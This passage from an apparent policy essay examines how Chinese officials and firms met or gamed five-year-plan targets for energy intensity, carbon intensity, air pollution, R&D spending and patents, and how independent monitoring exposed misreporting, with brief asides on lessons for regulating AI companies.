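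A simple example shows how much the revision could matter. Suppose the original figures put both energy use and GDP in 2005 at 100 units, for an intensity of 1, and the revision raises energy use to 105 and intensity to 1.05. A 19.06% cut from the revised level brings intensity to 0.8094 × 1.05 = 0.85, which is only 15% below the original level. The revision also raises the intensity needed to meet the 20% target from 0.80 to 0.84.

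The example holds GDP fixed, but statisticians revised GDP too. Naughton says the energy revision made the target significantly easier to reach, but he doesn't think anyone faked the result. Jin and colleagues cite the researcher Teng for a view that points the other way, that revisions to base-year energy and GDP explain why the country fell just short although nearly every province had succeeded. Both effects are possible, because a higher GDP figure for 2005 lowers the starting intensity and makes a given percentage cut harder, while a higher energy figure raises it and makes the cut easier. It is safer to say that the reported 19.06% could be off by several points than to put the true figure at 15%.

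### What the firms reported

In the final evaluation of the Top 1,000 firms, only 15 of 881, or 1.7%, had missed their targets. The firms reported their own figures to local governments, which passed them to the province and then the NDRC. The NDRC inspected some sites, but no independent body formally verified the savings.

Karplus, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *Herding Cats*, looked for signs of manipulation in these reports. They divided each firm's reported saving by its target and sorted the results into bands 2.5 percentage points wide. A firm's saving depends on its output as well as its efficiency, so it is very hard to land just above 100% on purpose. If firms reported honestly, there should be no sudden jump at that point. But the band from 100 to 102.5% had a spike, which was significant at the 99% level in a test comparing each band with the average of its two neighbours. The spike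 doesn't show which firms misreported, but it is strong evidence that many of them rounded their results up.

In 2011 the government expanded the programme to about 16,000 firms and institutions, including hotels and schools. It also monitored data more regularly and told banks to withhold loans from firms that missed their targets. The reported failure rate rose to 9.5% in 2012 and then fell to 7.1% by 2014. Newly added firms account for only part of the increase, since 8.7% of the 412 firms that researchers could trace through both phases failed in 2012.

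Karplus and colleagues think this probably reflects more honest reporting. In their model, a firm can spend money on saving energy or on making its report look better. If the penalty for missing the target is heavy and inspectors rarely catch false reports, the firm is better off lying. When lying becomes riskier, some firms admit they missed the target, so a regulator that improves its checks may see the compliance rate drop.

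Their evidence for the later period is thinner. The government published savings only for firms that missed their targets, so the researchers could not look for a spike just above the pass mark. Cheating would also have left unusually few firms just below it, but they found no such gap. They concede that some exaggeration may have continued. Failure may also have become more common because the cheapest savings had already been made. Jin and colleagues say that closing outdated plants could save little more energy by then.

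Firms that failed gave their reasons to provincial governments, and the NDRC later published the reasons for 803 failures. The most common, in 245 cases, was that the firm refused to cooperate or sent incomplete data. The NDRC named the Communist Party's Central Party School, which outranks it, among the institutions that sent incomplete data. Other firms had a fair complaint. For example, a power company in the city of Jixi said its two generators were already the most efficient of their type in the country, so a sister company agreed to take over its target.

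Larger private and foreign firms were more likely than smaller ones to miss their energy-saving targets, but larger firms owned by the central government were not. The heads of private firms faced no cadre evaluation, and local governments that relied on those firms' taxes had reason to enforce the targets leniently. Large private AI companies would have the same advantages.

### How the firms saved energy

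Even accurate reports would not have shown how the firms saved energy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, compared the Top 1,000 firms with firms in similar industries that were regulated only in later years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. The comparison suggests that the programme cut the regulated firms' energy use by about 16%. Their output also fell by about 20%, and the economists found no meaningful change in energy efficiency.

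Part of the production had moved to other firms. Many of the regulated firms belonged to conglomerates, and their affiliates outside the programme increased output by about 12%. The increase occurred only in affiliates in the same narrow line of business as the regulated firm, so coincidence is unlikely. The economists calculate that conglomerates shifted 40% of the lost output to affiliates. Unrelated competitors also expanded. After allowing for these shifts, the economists estimate that the programme reduced energy use by 4%, equal to about 48 million tonnes of coal a year.

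Officials had judged the programme by comparing each firm's energy use with its own past use, which misses energy use that shifts to other firms. Chen and colleagues estimate that targets for whole conglomerates, set using public ownership records, could have saved 10% more energy with the same loss of welfare. A limit on named AI companies would have the same weakness if their affiliates could still do the restricted work.

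### Did the plan succeed?

Heilmann and Melton use the energy target as an example of fairly successful planning. They say planners chose a simple indicator that was easy to monitor, divided the target among governments and companies, made careers depend on meeting it, and nearly met it.

Naughton questions how well anyone could monitor the indicator, because people can manipulate both energy use and GDP when local figures are added up into a national total. He also notes that energy intensity fell about as much from 2005 to 2010 as in most five-year periods since 1980, and that some recovery was likely anyway after the bad years before 2005.

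Naughton's main objection is that the target did not bring the more balanced growth planners wanted. The trade surplus grew sharply and investment rose to unprecedented levels. The research organisation Climate Policy Initiative records that China's total emissions grew by 33.6% over the period. Heilmann and Melton concede that the shift from energy-intensive industries to services was the least successful part of the campaign, and Naughton thinks this weakens their case more than they acknowledge.

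Naughton is right about the structure of the economy, since his opponents largely agree with him. It is less clear that the order made no difference to energy use. A return to the long-run trend might explain the national figure, but not why regulated firms cut their energy use by so much more than similar firms outside the programme. The target did change companies' behaviour, although they mostly complied by producing less.

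### The missed target and the power shortages

Planners tried to correct some of these faults in the 12th plan. The NDRC and the provinces exchanged several rounds of proposals, and the final targets ranged from 10% to 18%. Each province also had to meet yearly goals, so that it would not leave everything to the last months. In *Getting off the roller-coaster*, Qi, a professor of environmental policy at Tsinghua University, called the reduction in energy intensity in early 2011 unsatisfactory and blamed the legacy of the stimulus. China nevertheless met its national target by 2015, according to Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can't provide strong support*.

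The 13th plan set a target of cutting energy intensity by 15% by 2020 and capped total energy use. China stayed under the cap but missed the intensity target. Ningxia, Xinjiang and Liaoning were already off track in 2017, and by the first three quarters of 2020 more than a third of provinces were. Provincial planning officials blamed hasty approval of too many energy-intensive projects. Poorer provinces with cheap coal had been attracting heavy industries that the richer east no longer wanted.

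Dialogue Earth's *Provinces criticised for missing energy intensity targets* reports that central inspectors later found some provinces had barely tried. In Shanxi, 71 of the 101 energy-intensive projects under construction had no approval. The province had also raised its limit on coal's share of energy use from 73% to 80%, and was on course to exceed even the looser limit. Guangxi's government only reprimanded its cities verbally when they failed. Penalties that were strong on paper had become weak in provinces where the target conflicted with growth. The inspectors' reports were candid, but they appeared after the plan had ended.

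Officials elsewhere still resorted to restricting power use. Zhejiang did so in late 2020 to stay within its limit on energy consumption, which greatly inconvenienced residents.

Much larger shortages followed in the autumn of 2021, when power cuts affected about 20 provinces. The main cause was a coal shortage. The price of coal had soared while the government limited what power stations could charge, so many of them lost money by generating electricity. The energy targets made the power cuts worse in some places. In August the NDRC had warned nine provinces whose energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year, and some of them then rationed electricity to factories. That December, the leadership exempted new renewable energy and fuel used as a raw material from the limits on total energy use.

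### How 12% became 17.7%

The 14th plan required an 18% cut in carbon intensity by 2025. When the government set this target in 2021, analysts expected China to beat it, according to *Q&A*, a guide for Carbon Brief (Patel, 2026). By September 2025, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, was saying the target had become more challenging, citing the pandemic and trade tensions.

Until then, outsiders could reproduce the official yearly figures by multiplying China's reported use of coal, oil and gas by the official emissions factor for each fuel and dividing the total by GDP. Using this method, Myllyvirta (2026) calculated in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that emissions per unit of GDP fell by 12.4% from 2020 to 2025. In March 2026, the table of indicators in the 15th plan listed the cut as 17.7%.

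The new figure for the fall in carbon intensity, 17.7% rather than 12.4%, halves the implied growth in emissions between 2020 and 2025, from about 14% to about 7%. The two sets of figures imply that GDP grew by about 30% over the five years. Emissions in 2025 were therefore 1.30 × 0.876 = 1.14 times their 2020 level if intensity fell by 12.4%, or 1.30 × 0.823 = 1.07 times if it fell by 17.7%.

The government had changed what it counted. The old measure covered fossil fuels that companies burned for energy and those they used as raw material, mostly in chemicals. A footnote in the February 2026 statistical report describes the new one as covering "energy activities and industrial production". The new measure appears to include emissions from industrial processes, such as making cement, and exclude fuels used as raw material. Both changes lower the growth rate, because cement output fell by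 30% as construction slowed and the raw-material share of fossil fuel use rose from 7% to 13%.

Myllyvirta tried to rebuild the official result from published data on fuel, cement, metals, plastics and waste.

| Basis | Rise in emissions, 2020–2025 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Old definition | 1,430 |
| New definition, as he reconstructs it | 1,070 |
| Implied by the official 17.7% | 690 |

The change of definition accounts for about half of the difference. The remaining 380 million tonnes have no public explanation, and he suspects that some emissions from the chemical industry are no longer counted. When a plant turns coal into the ingredients of plastic, for example, only about 30% of the carbon stays in the product and the rest goes into the air. If statisticians treat the coal as raw material and nobody measures the plant's process emissions, the statistics leave out the carbon it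 releases.

Three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress defend the new measure in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*. They argue that it places cement, steel and chemical processes under a binding target for the first time, and that a rebound in cement would now count against officials. They add that China's international pledge for 2030 depends on a separate national inventory of emissions. They also warn that GDP revisions make it risky to calculate emissions from intensity, a reasonable caution about the missing 380 million tonnes.

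These are good reasons to use a broader measure from 2026 onwards, but not to judge a target from 2021 by a definition that nobody had announced at the time. The specialists estimate a cut of 13 to 15% on the old basis, so they too think China missed the target as originally set. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates countries' climate policies, reaches the same conclusion in *REACTION*.

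The new definition also loosens the next target. Myllyvirta told Patel that a 17% cut by 2030 now allows emissions to rise by 3 to 6%, whereas the old definition would have required them to fall by 2%.

Outsiders could discover the change because the government still publishes figures for coal, cement and plastics. Those figures come from the same state, so they are not fully independent evidence, but it is harder to adjust dozens of related statistics consistently than to redefine one indicator.

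### The end of the binding energy target

China had revised its measure of energy intensity in a similar way a few years earlier. It now excludes fuels used as raw material and all energy from non-fossil sources. On this basis, CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported a fall of 5.1% in 2025. The 15th plan then dropped the binding target. The consultancy Enerdata reports that China still aims for a cut of about 10% by 2030, but the plan's table of main indicators does not include this goal.

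There was a sound argument for dropping it. A limit on energy use treats solar power the same as coal power, and Chinese researchers had complained for years that it discouraged renewables. The environmentalist Ma Jun told Patel that controlling carbon instead would leave more room for renewables and tighten limits on fossil fuels. The government had intended to pair carbon intensity with a cap on total emissions, but the plan gives no figure for that cap.

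The switch also replaces an indicator that officials had learned to check. Since 2006 the provinces had built up offices to audit the energy figures that companies submit. In 2021 Song Ranping of the World Resources Institute told Dialogue Earth that China had a developed system for verifying energy use, though problems remained. Carbon emissions were verified only in cities with emissions trading, and the national greenhouse gas inventory was six years behind. As of May 2026, the latest official inventory covered 2021.

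## Air-pollution targets and independent measurement

The 11th plan also set a binding target of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2010. Sulphur dioxide comes mostly from burning coal, and satellites can detect it. NASA launched an instrument for that purpose in 2004, so researchers can compare the figures Chinese officials reported with independent satellite readings.

### The sulphur dioxide target

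The 10th plan had set the same 10% goal, but it lacked political backing and emissions did not fall. Stoerk (2018) reports in *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China* that, for the next attempt, the environment agency had signed binding agreements with the provinces by May 2006, for cuts ranging from zero to more than 25%. The targets had veto status in the evaluation of provincial leaders.

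At first the agency could not check the results, because its emissions data were poor and easy to misreport. In 2008 the government made the agency a ministry, and it began to track the gas independently of the provinces.

Stoerk compared provinces with strict and lenient targets, before and after the plan began. Where the target was stricter by one standard deviation (a typical difference between provinces), the satellite readings fell by 11%. Provincial governments at first responded mainly with words. The same difference in targets went with 30% more official statements about air pollution, while real cuts came later, mainly from closing small, inefficient power plants. The timing suggests that better central monitoring helped but doesn't prove it, because Stoerk found no larger effect in places with more enforcement staff, and closing plants takes time in any case.

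According to Wang, the share of coal-fired power plants with pollution-control equipment rose from 10% in 2005 to 86% in 2010. Some operators left the equipment switched off, but satellite data suggest that most of it eventually ran. *India Is Overtaking China as the World’s Largest Emitter* (2017) estimates that Chinese users released 12 to 16 grams of sulphur dioxide per kilogram of coal before 2007 and 2 to 3 grams by 2015, which means controls were removing about 80% of potential emissions.

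The cuts cost more than necessary because the central government required the most from the coastal provinces, where reductions were expensive. Stoerk calculates that trading between provinces would have lowered the average cost from $437 to $323 a tonne.

### Blue-sky days and the pass-mark test

Cities had a separate incentive to report clean air. From 2000 the government required 113 of them to publish a daily air pollution index. The index was based on whichever pollutant was worst that day among sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day".

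In China's annual environmental assessment of cities, a city could earn up to 20 points for blue-sky days, which were days with an air pollution index of 100 or lower. It got full marks if they made up 85% of the year, and between 30% and 85% each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. From 2007, a city also needed 85% to qualify as a national "model city", according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012). City governments took the air measurements on which they were scored.

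In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) had no true readings to compare with the reported ones, so they looked for a sudden jump in the number of days at the pass mark. Researchers later used the same approach on the Top 1,000 firms' energy reports. In a hypothetical city, a day passes if PM10 is no higher than 150 micrograms per cubic metre, and ten years of readings are sorted into narrow bands. If officials report honestly, the number of days changes gradually from one band to the next. If they shave a few micrograms off 30 of the 51 days that narrowly failed, only 21 days remain just above the limit and the other 30 are added just below it, which creates a sudden jump.

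| PM10, micrograms | 141–145 | 146–150 (pass) | 151–155 (fail) | 156–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days, honest city | 57 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| Days, city that shaves readings | 57 | 84 | 21 | 48 |

The test estimates how common readings are just either side of the pass mark, then takes the logarithm of the failing side's figure minus the logarithm of the passing side's. The result is ln 51 − ln 54, or −0.06, for the honest city and ln 21 − ln 84, or −1.39, for the other. The test marks a city as suspect if its result is so far below zero that chance is unlikely to explain it. The real test fits smooth curves to each side instead of comparing two bands.

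Real cuts in pollution should not produce the same pattern. Some cities temporarily closed factories to gain blue-sky days, which could bring many days under the limit. But mayors can't control the wind, so they can't reliably hold pollution at 149 rather than 151. Closures would therefore produce a cluster of passing days, but no sudden drop in the number of days at 150.

Ghanem and Zhang ran the test on confidential concentration data for 2001 to 2010, because the formula that converts concentrations into the published index can itself create jumps. The PM10 figures of 61 cities, 55% of the sample, failed the test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing failed, while Shanghai passed. The researchers found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day met the air-quality standard.

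They also compared pairs of similar cities in the same province, using visibility records from weather stations, whose staff had no reason to lie. Suspicious reports were more likely on clear days with little wind, when a false figure would be hard to notice. City officials may not have needed to invent numbers, because a daily PM10 average required only twelve hours of data. They could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

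In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year. The pass-mark test cannot detect manipulation if a city subtracts the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution shifts and no jump appears. Ghanem and Zhang thought this unlikely in practice.

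### What automation revealed

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of PM2.5, the finer particles that do the most harm to health. The readings were usually worse than the official figures, which the public increasingly doubted. In 2012 the government revised its air-quality standards and started to build an automated national monitoring network, which 74 cities had to join by January 2013 and 116 more within the following year.

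Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) used the switch as an experiment in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Cities bought new instruments for PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide but kept their existing PM10 instruments and methods. After the switch, the PM10 readings went straight to the central government and the public every hour instead of passing through the local environmental bureau. If the bureaus had been reporting honestly, the PM10 figures should not have changed on the day of the switch.

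When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 at 654 stations in 123 cities jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze and readings at US diplomatic posts in five Chinese cities did not jump. Some cities chose their own starting date and might have picked a season that hid the change, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that automated exactly on their deadline. Stricter rules on how many hours of data a station needed did not explain the jump.

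The economists could test 74 cities individually and found significant under-reporting in 33. Poorer and dirtier cities were more likely to under-report. After monitoring was automated, the readings no longer bunched at the thresholds.

A jump this large also shows a limit of the pass-mark test, which identified a real problem but could not measure its extent. Lowering the figures by a few micrograms on days that narrowly failed would barely change a city's average, so by 2012 many cities must have been lowering their figures much more widely.

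Citizens had made decisions based on the false figures. Online searches for face masks tripled after monitoring was automated, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20%. Publicity about the new network may explain some of these increases.

### Power plants that measured themselves

Automated measurement helps less when the party being judged still maintains the instruments. Since 2007 the environment authorities had required many large coal-burning plants to install monitors in their chimneys, and from late 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to post hourly readings online. In July 2014 the sulphur dioxide limit for existing power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which were populous and heavily polluted.

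Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied 256 plants in four provinces. The plants' own monitors showed SO2 concentrations falling by 13.9% after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. To compare these readings with satellite data, the researchers kept only the 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres, because a satellite cannot separate one plant's emissions from those of its neighbours.

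| Isolated plants | Fall on plants' own monitors | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Outside key regions | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| In key regions | 50.9% | None |

A satellite reading covers pollution from all sources in an area, so it should fall by less than the reading in one chimney. Outside the key regions, when the researchers included only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the two measures fell by almost the same amount, about 27%. In the key regions, where the limit was hardest to meet, the reported improvement was largest, but the satellite data showed no improvement.

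This last result is based on few plants, and its margin of error allows for a real fall of almost a fifth, but not one in proportion to what the monitors recorded. Nearby factories do not seem to explain the discrepancy, because their emissions did not rise. Plants may have falsified readings or shifted production to boilers without monitors. In the key regions, plants also tended to report much better results after gaps of several weeks in their data.

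Falsification was far from universal, since almost half the plants in key regions were still reporting in 2016 that they exceeded the limit. But the penalties for false data had been lower than those for breaking the limit, so lying could be advantageous, as it had been under the energy targets.

### Taking the stations away from the cities

City governments still maintained the stations in the automated network, and some officials who could no longer edit the data interfered with the equipment instead. In December 2016 China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitors a crime, as Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports. Six months later a court in Xi'an sentenced seven people, including the heads of two local environmental offices, to more than a year in prison. Further cases followed, and the ministry admitted that punishments had been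 too weak to deter officials, according to Li's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

During 2016 the central government transferred almost 1,500 air-quality monitoring stations from city governments to six private companies, which it chose by tender and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities soon gained influence over these companies. A city could not choose its monitor, but it could hire the same company for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. Among cities and companies that did any business together, the chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

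After a city signed its first contract with its monitor, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite estimates stayed the same. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station than against those farther away. Cities decided when to sign, so the timing was not randomized, but their readings had not been falling in the months before. The distortion is much smaller than the one that automation exposed, which suggests that officials can distort the figures less by bribing a monitor indirectly, through a publicly listed contract, than by writing the figures themselves.

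A national regulation on environmental monitoring took effect in January 2026. It separates public monitoring from the monitoring that companies must do themselves, and it penalizes falsification and interference, as Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system* explains. Companies that provide monitoring services must also register with the authorities, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025).

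### How much the air improved

Satellite haze readings fell between 2011 and 2016, even as automated monitoring pushed up the reported PM10 figures. The official record therefore looked worst when the air was already improving, so the evidence above does not show that the targets failed.

The 12th plan added a target of cutting nitrogen oxides by 10% from 2010 to 2015. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) examined satellite data for 18 heavily polluted areas. Nitrogen dioxide there rose until about 2011 and then dropped sharply, in good agreement with the official inventories. In this case, the government had accurately reported a real success.

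Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) gives an average PM2.5 level of 72 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013, when only three of the 74 cities with real-time data met the national standard of 35. The official average for 2025 was 28. The monitoring network grew between those years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the expansion alone cannot explain a fall of about 60%. The environment ministry puts the fall from 2020 to 2025 at 20%, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Ecology and Environment* (2026).

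The evidence for 2016 to 2018 is less certain. Fisman and colleagues compared the worst reading in each city each month and found a continuing decline in the station data but not in the satellite estimates. This comparison covers peaks rather than averages, and the contracts can explain only part of the gap.

### Why outsiders could check

Sulphur dioxide can be measured in the air, independently of what a plant manager reports. It breaks down quickly, so the amount above a plant reflects what the plant has released recently. Energy savings leave no such physical trace. In *How Does Target-Based Performance Evaluation Affect the Accuracy of Energy-Saving Data*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used satellite images of night-time lights to correct the GDP figures in energy-intensity calculations, but their method still gave official growth rates a weight of 85%. A later section considers whether data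 centres leave a more useful trace.

The number of sensors also made the data harder to falsify. More than 1,600 stations report every hour, and a reading that disagrees with those nearby triggers an alert, so an official would have to falsify several stations consistently. But monitoring only helps where the sensors can detect pollution. A river station detects pollution only from upstream, and officials tightened the rules there while neglecting polluters downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

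Neither advantage would have exposed the false figures without a second source that city officials did not control. Local control is a problem outside China too. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a study of the United States, found that a monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. A second source also has to be built without data from the first. Fisman and colleagues rejected one detailed set of satellite-based estimates because its makers had combined the images with readings from the same ground stations.

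In most of these cases, the central government wanted accurate pollution data from its cities and had the power to take control of the monitoring instruments away from them. CGTN reports that it plans to add more satellites and unmanned equipment by 2030. *Plan to Improve Eco-environmental Monitoring* (Gong, 2026) describes the network as covering space, air, ground and sea. The new equipment will help Beijing check on local officials, but it will be less useful to anyone trying to verify Beijing's own claims. Foreign satellites remain the better evidence for that, since Beijing redefined carbon intensity when its own target was at stake.

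## Research spending and patents as targets

Research is hard to measure directly, so China's planners have set targets for things they can count, mainly research spending and patents. The spending goal dates from a science plan for 2006 to 2020. According to India's Ministry of Finance (2021), the plan called for research and development (R&D) spending to rise from 1.35% of GDP in 2005 to 2.5% in 2020. The five-year plans set interim spending targets, and from 2011 they also set a target for the number of invention patents held per 10,000 people.

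| Plan | R&D goal | R&D result | Patent goal per 10,000 people | Patent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 2% of GDP | 1.75% | None | – |
| 2011–2015 | 2.2% of GDP | 2.1% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 2016–2020 | 2.5% of GDP | About 2.4% | 12 | 15.8 |
| 2021–2025 | Growth above 7% a year | About 10% a year, to 2.8% of GDP | 12 "high-value" | 16 |
| 2026–2030 | Growth above 7% a year | – | Above 22 "high-value" | – |

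China missed its target for R&D spending as a share of GDP three times in a row but easily beat both of its early patent targets. A senior legislator told a forum that the R&D share was the only economic or social target China missed in the 12th plan, the South China Morning Post reported. *China Behind on Four Major Components of Five Year Plan* (Zhao, 2018) reports that in 2018 the head of the NDRC listed the share among four of 25 targets that were running behind. It was still only 2.44% in 2021, according to China Banking News. Companies have to spend real money to raise the R&D figure, whereas a patent costs little more than fees, which local governments often paid.

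The 14th plan then replaced the share with a growth rate of more than 7% a year, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Spending rose from about 2.44 trillion yuan in 2020 to 3.92 trillion in 2025, or roughly 10% a year before adjusting for inflation. Planners kept the 7% target for 2026 to 2030. Yicai's *China Aims to Boost R&D Spending by Over 7% Per Year* reports that they had considered the existing trend and what companies could afford, so they knew spending was already growing faster than the target.

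Falling prices make the spending target even easier to meet, because growth under the 15th plan is measured at constant prices. Spending in 2025 grew by 8.1% in nominal yuan (Lu and Liu, 2026, *Sci-tech Force Strengthened Amid GDP Growth in 2025*) but by 9.1% at constant prices.

Science and Technology Daily's *China's Sci-tech Leap During 14th FYP Period* (2025) says that China met all three of the plan's main innovation indicators early. The plan's text, though not its table of indicators, also set a goal of spending more than 8% of R&D money on basic research, but China's State Council (2026) puts the 2025 share at 7.08%.

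### The tax threshold

A Chinese tax break shows how companies respond when reporting more research can lower their taxes. China's corporate tax rate has been 25% since 2008, but a company that the government certifies as high-tech pays only 15%. To qualify, it must spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D and meet other conditions. Under the 2008 rules, the minimum was 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones.

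Because the lower rate covers all of a firm's profit, a firm just below the threshold gains a lot by crossing it. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 80 million and R&D at 2.9% of sales. It pays 20 million in tax. By spending 1 million more on R&D, it reaches 3% and cuts its tax bill to about 12 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Small firms bunched just above 6% of sales in reported R&D, medium-sized firms just above 4% and large firms just above 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold for the tax break. Large foreign-owned firms had their own low tax rates until 2008 and bunched at 3% only after that. The economists estimate that by 2011 the tax break had raised reported R&D by about 25% among large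 firms near enough to the threshold to respond, 17% among medium-sized firms and 10% among small ones.

Some of the increase was other spending relabeled as R&D. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, alongside travel, office equipment and administrative salaries, so a firm can move a cost from one line to another. Other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at each threshold. Among large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The economists found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures, which tax officials can compare with invoices from business partners. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, told Duke's student newspaper that firms were "gaming the system a little bit" (Duke Chronicle, *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*, 2018).

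Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported. The median participant also increased its real research by 16.4%. Relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. For example, if a firm raised its real research spending from 100 to 116.4, and 24.2% of the R&D it reported was relabelled, it would report about 154. Only about 16 of the extra 54 would be new research. This is a rough guide because it combines a median with an average.

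The economists estimate that real R&D still made firms more productive, with a doubling raising productivity by 9%, within the range found in studies of richer countries. They concede that some firms may have started counting research they had previously overlooked, but their main results hold if that explains a quarter of the drop in other expenses.

They argue that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common, because fewer firms claim the benefit and inspectors can check each one more closely. This advantage has probably shrunk as the number of qualifying firms has grown. *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports 504,000 high-tech enterprises at the end of 2025. Nobody knows whether relabelling has grown too. The 24.2% estimate covers manufacturers more than a decade ago, so it should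 not be deducted from today's national total.

A rule that AI companies must spend some share of their budget on safety research would face the same difficulty. Much of the engineering that makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so a company could meet the rule by relabeling work it was already doing as safety research.

### Paying for patents

High-tech certification also requires a company to own intellectual property, which gave firms a reason to file for patents, and local subsidies gave them another. IIPLA's *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity* says that the subsidies often exceeded the cost of filing, so applicants could profit from patenting ideas that nobody would use. Many of the weakest patents were utility models, which cover minor improvements, cost less and get a less thorough examination. *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent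 Subsidies* (2021), a post on the China IPR blog, adds that patent filings could help people get local residence permits or shorter prison sentences.

Officials also had numerical targets to meet. According to China IPR's summary, a 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology* found that government targets had raised the number of patents and lowered their quality. Patents filed near the end of the year received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that applicants had rushed weak ideas through to meet annual targets.

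In January 2021 China's patent office, CNIPA, tried to stop this. Its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration* (2021) told local governments to end subsidies for patent applications by June. They could still subsidise granted patents, but only up to half of the official fees, and had to phase out those payments by 2025. The office also banned binding targets for applications, quotas for companies and patent agencies, and contests between localities to file the most.

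The official reason for ending patent subsidies, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022), was to get rid of applications that could not protect innovation. Foreign pressure may have contributed, since the US patent office had just published a report on how subsidies inflated Chinese filings.

The ban was weaker than it looked. China IPR points out that CNIPA had addressed it to provincial patent offices, and that it might not bind the cities and other agencies that paid many of the subsidies. National Law Review's *China's Sanya City Issues New Patent Subsidy Measures* (2021) reports that the city of Sanya announced new payments of up to 5,000 yuan for each domestic invention patent in November 2021. Companies had also kept filing after earlier subsidy cuts, because patents still affected their taxes, chances of a stock-market listing and access to government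 projects.

Beijing also continued to count patents. On the day of the notice, CNIPA reported 15.8 patents per 10,000 people, well above the target of 12. A month earlier, the science ministry had set a target of 35 per 10,000 people by 2025 for Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces.

Tougher examination may have had more effect. Since January 2024, examiners have had explicit rules for rejecting utility models that plainly lack inventiveness, and the number granted had fallen by the end of 2025, according to *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*.

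### What "high-value" means

The 14th plan kept the patent target but counted only "high-value" invention patents. CNIPA includes a patent if it is in force and meets any one of five conditions:

- it belongs to a "strategic emerging industry", an official category that includes information technology, biotechnology, new materials and new energy;
- its owner also holds a patent on the invention abroad;
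- its owner has kept it in force for more than ten years;
- its owner has used it as security for a large loan;
- it has won a national science prize or the China Patent Award.

An owner who pays for foreign patents or ten years of renewal fees probably thinks the invention is worth something. Belonging to a favoured industry is much weaker evidence of a patent's value, because it depends on the patent's subject, and a useless battery patent qualifies as easily as a good one.

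In 2020 China had 15.8 invention patents per 10,000 people, of which 6.3 were classed as high-value. By 2025 it had 16 high-value patents per 10,000 people, slightly more than the figure for all invention patents five years earlier. Chinese inventions may have improved a great deal, but growth this fast also suggests that the criteria for "high-value" are easy to meet.

There is little direct evidence of gaming. Gaming would also be harder to detect than false air-quality readings, because most of the conditions have no numerical threshold around which suspicious cases would cluster. An applicant could describe an ordinary invention so that it falls within a favoured industry, and a city could help pay for foreign filings. The new target puts less pressure on applicants and cities, since going from 16 to 22 by 2030 requires growth of about 7% a year, compared with about 20% a year under the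 previous plan.

### What the targets changed

Research spending was rising long before the 2006 science plan. Chen and colleagues report that private-sector R&D was 0.5% of GDP in 1996, about the same as in India, and above 1.5% by 2011. Chinese companies would have spent more on research under almost any plan as the country grew richer and they moved into more advanced products. The spending target was also anticipatory, so no official had to answer for missing it.

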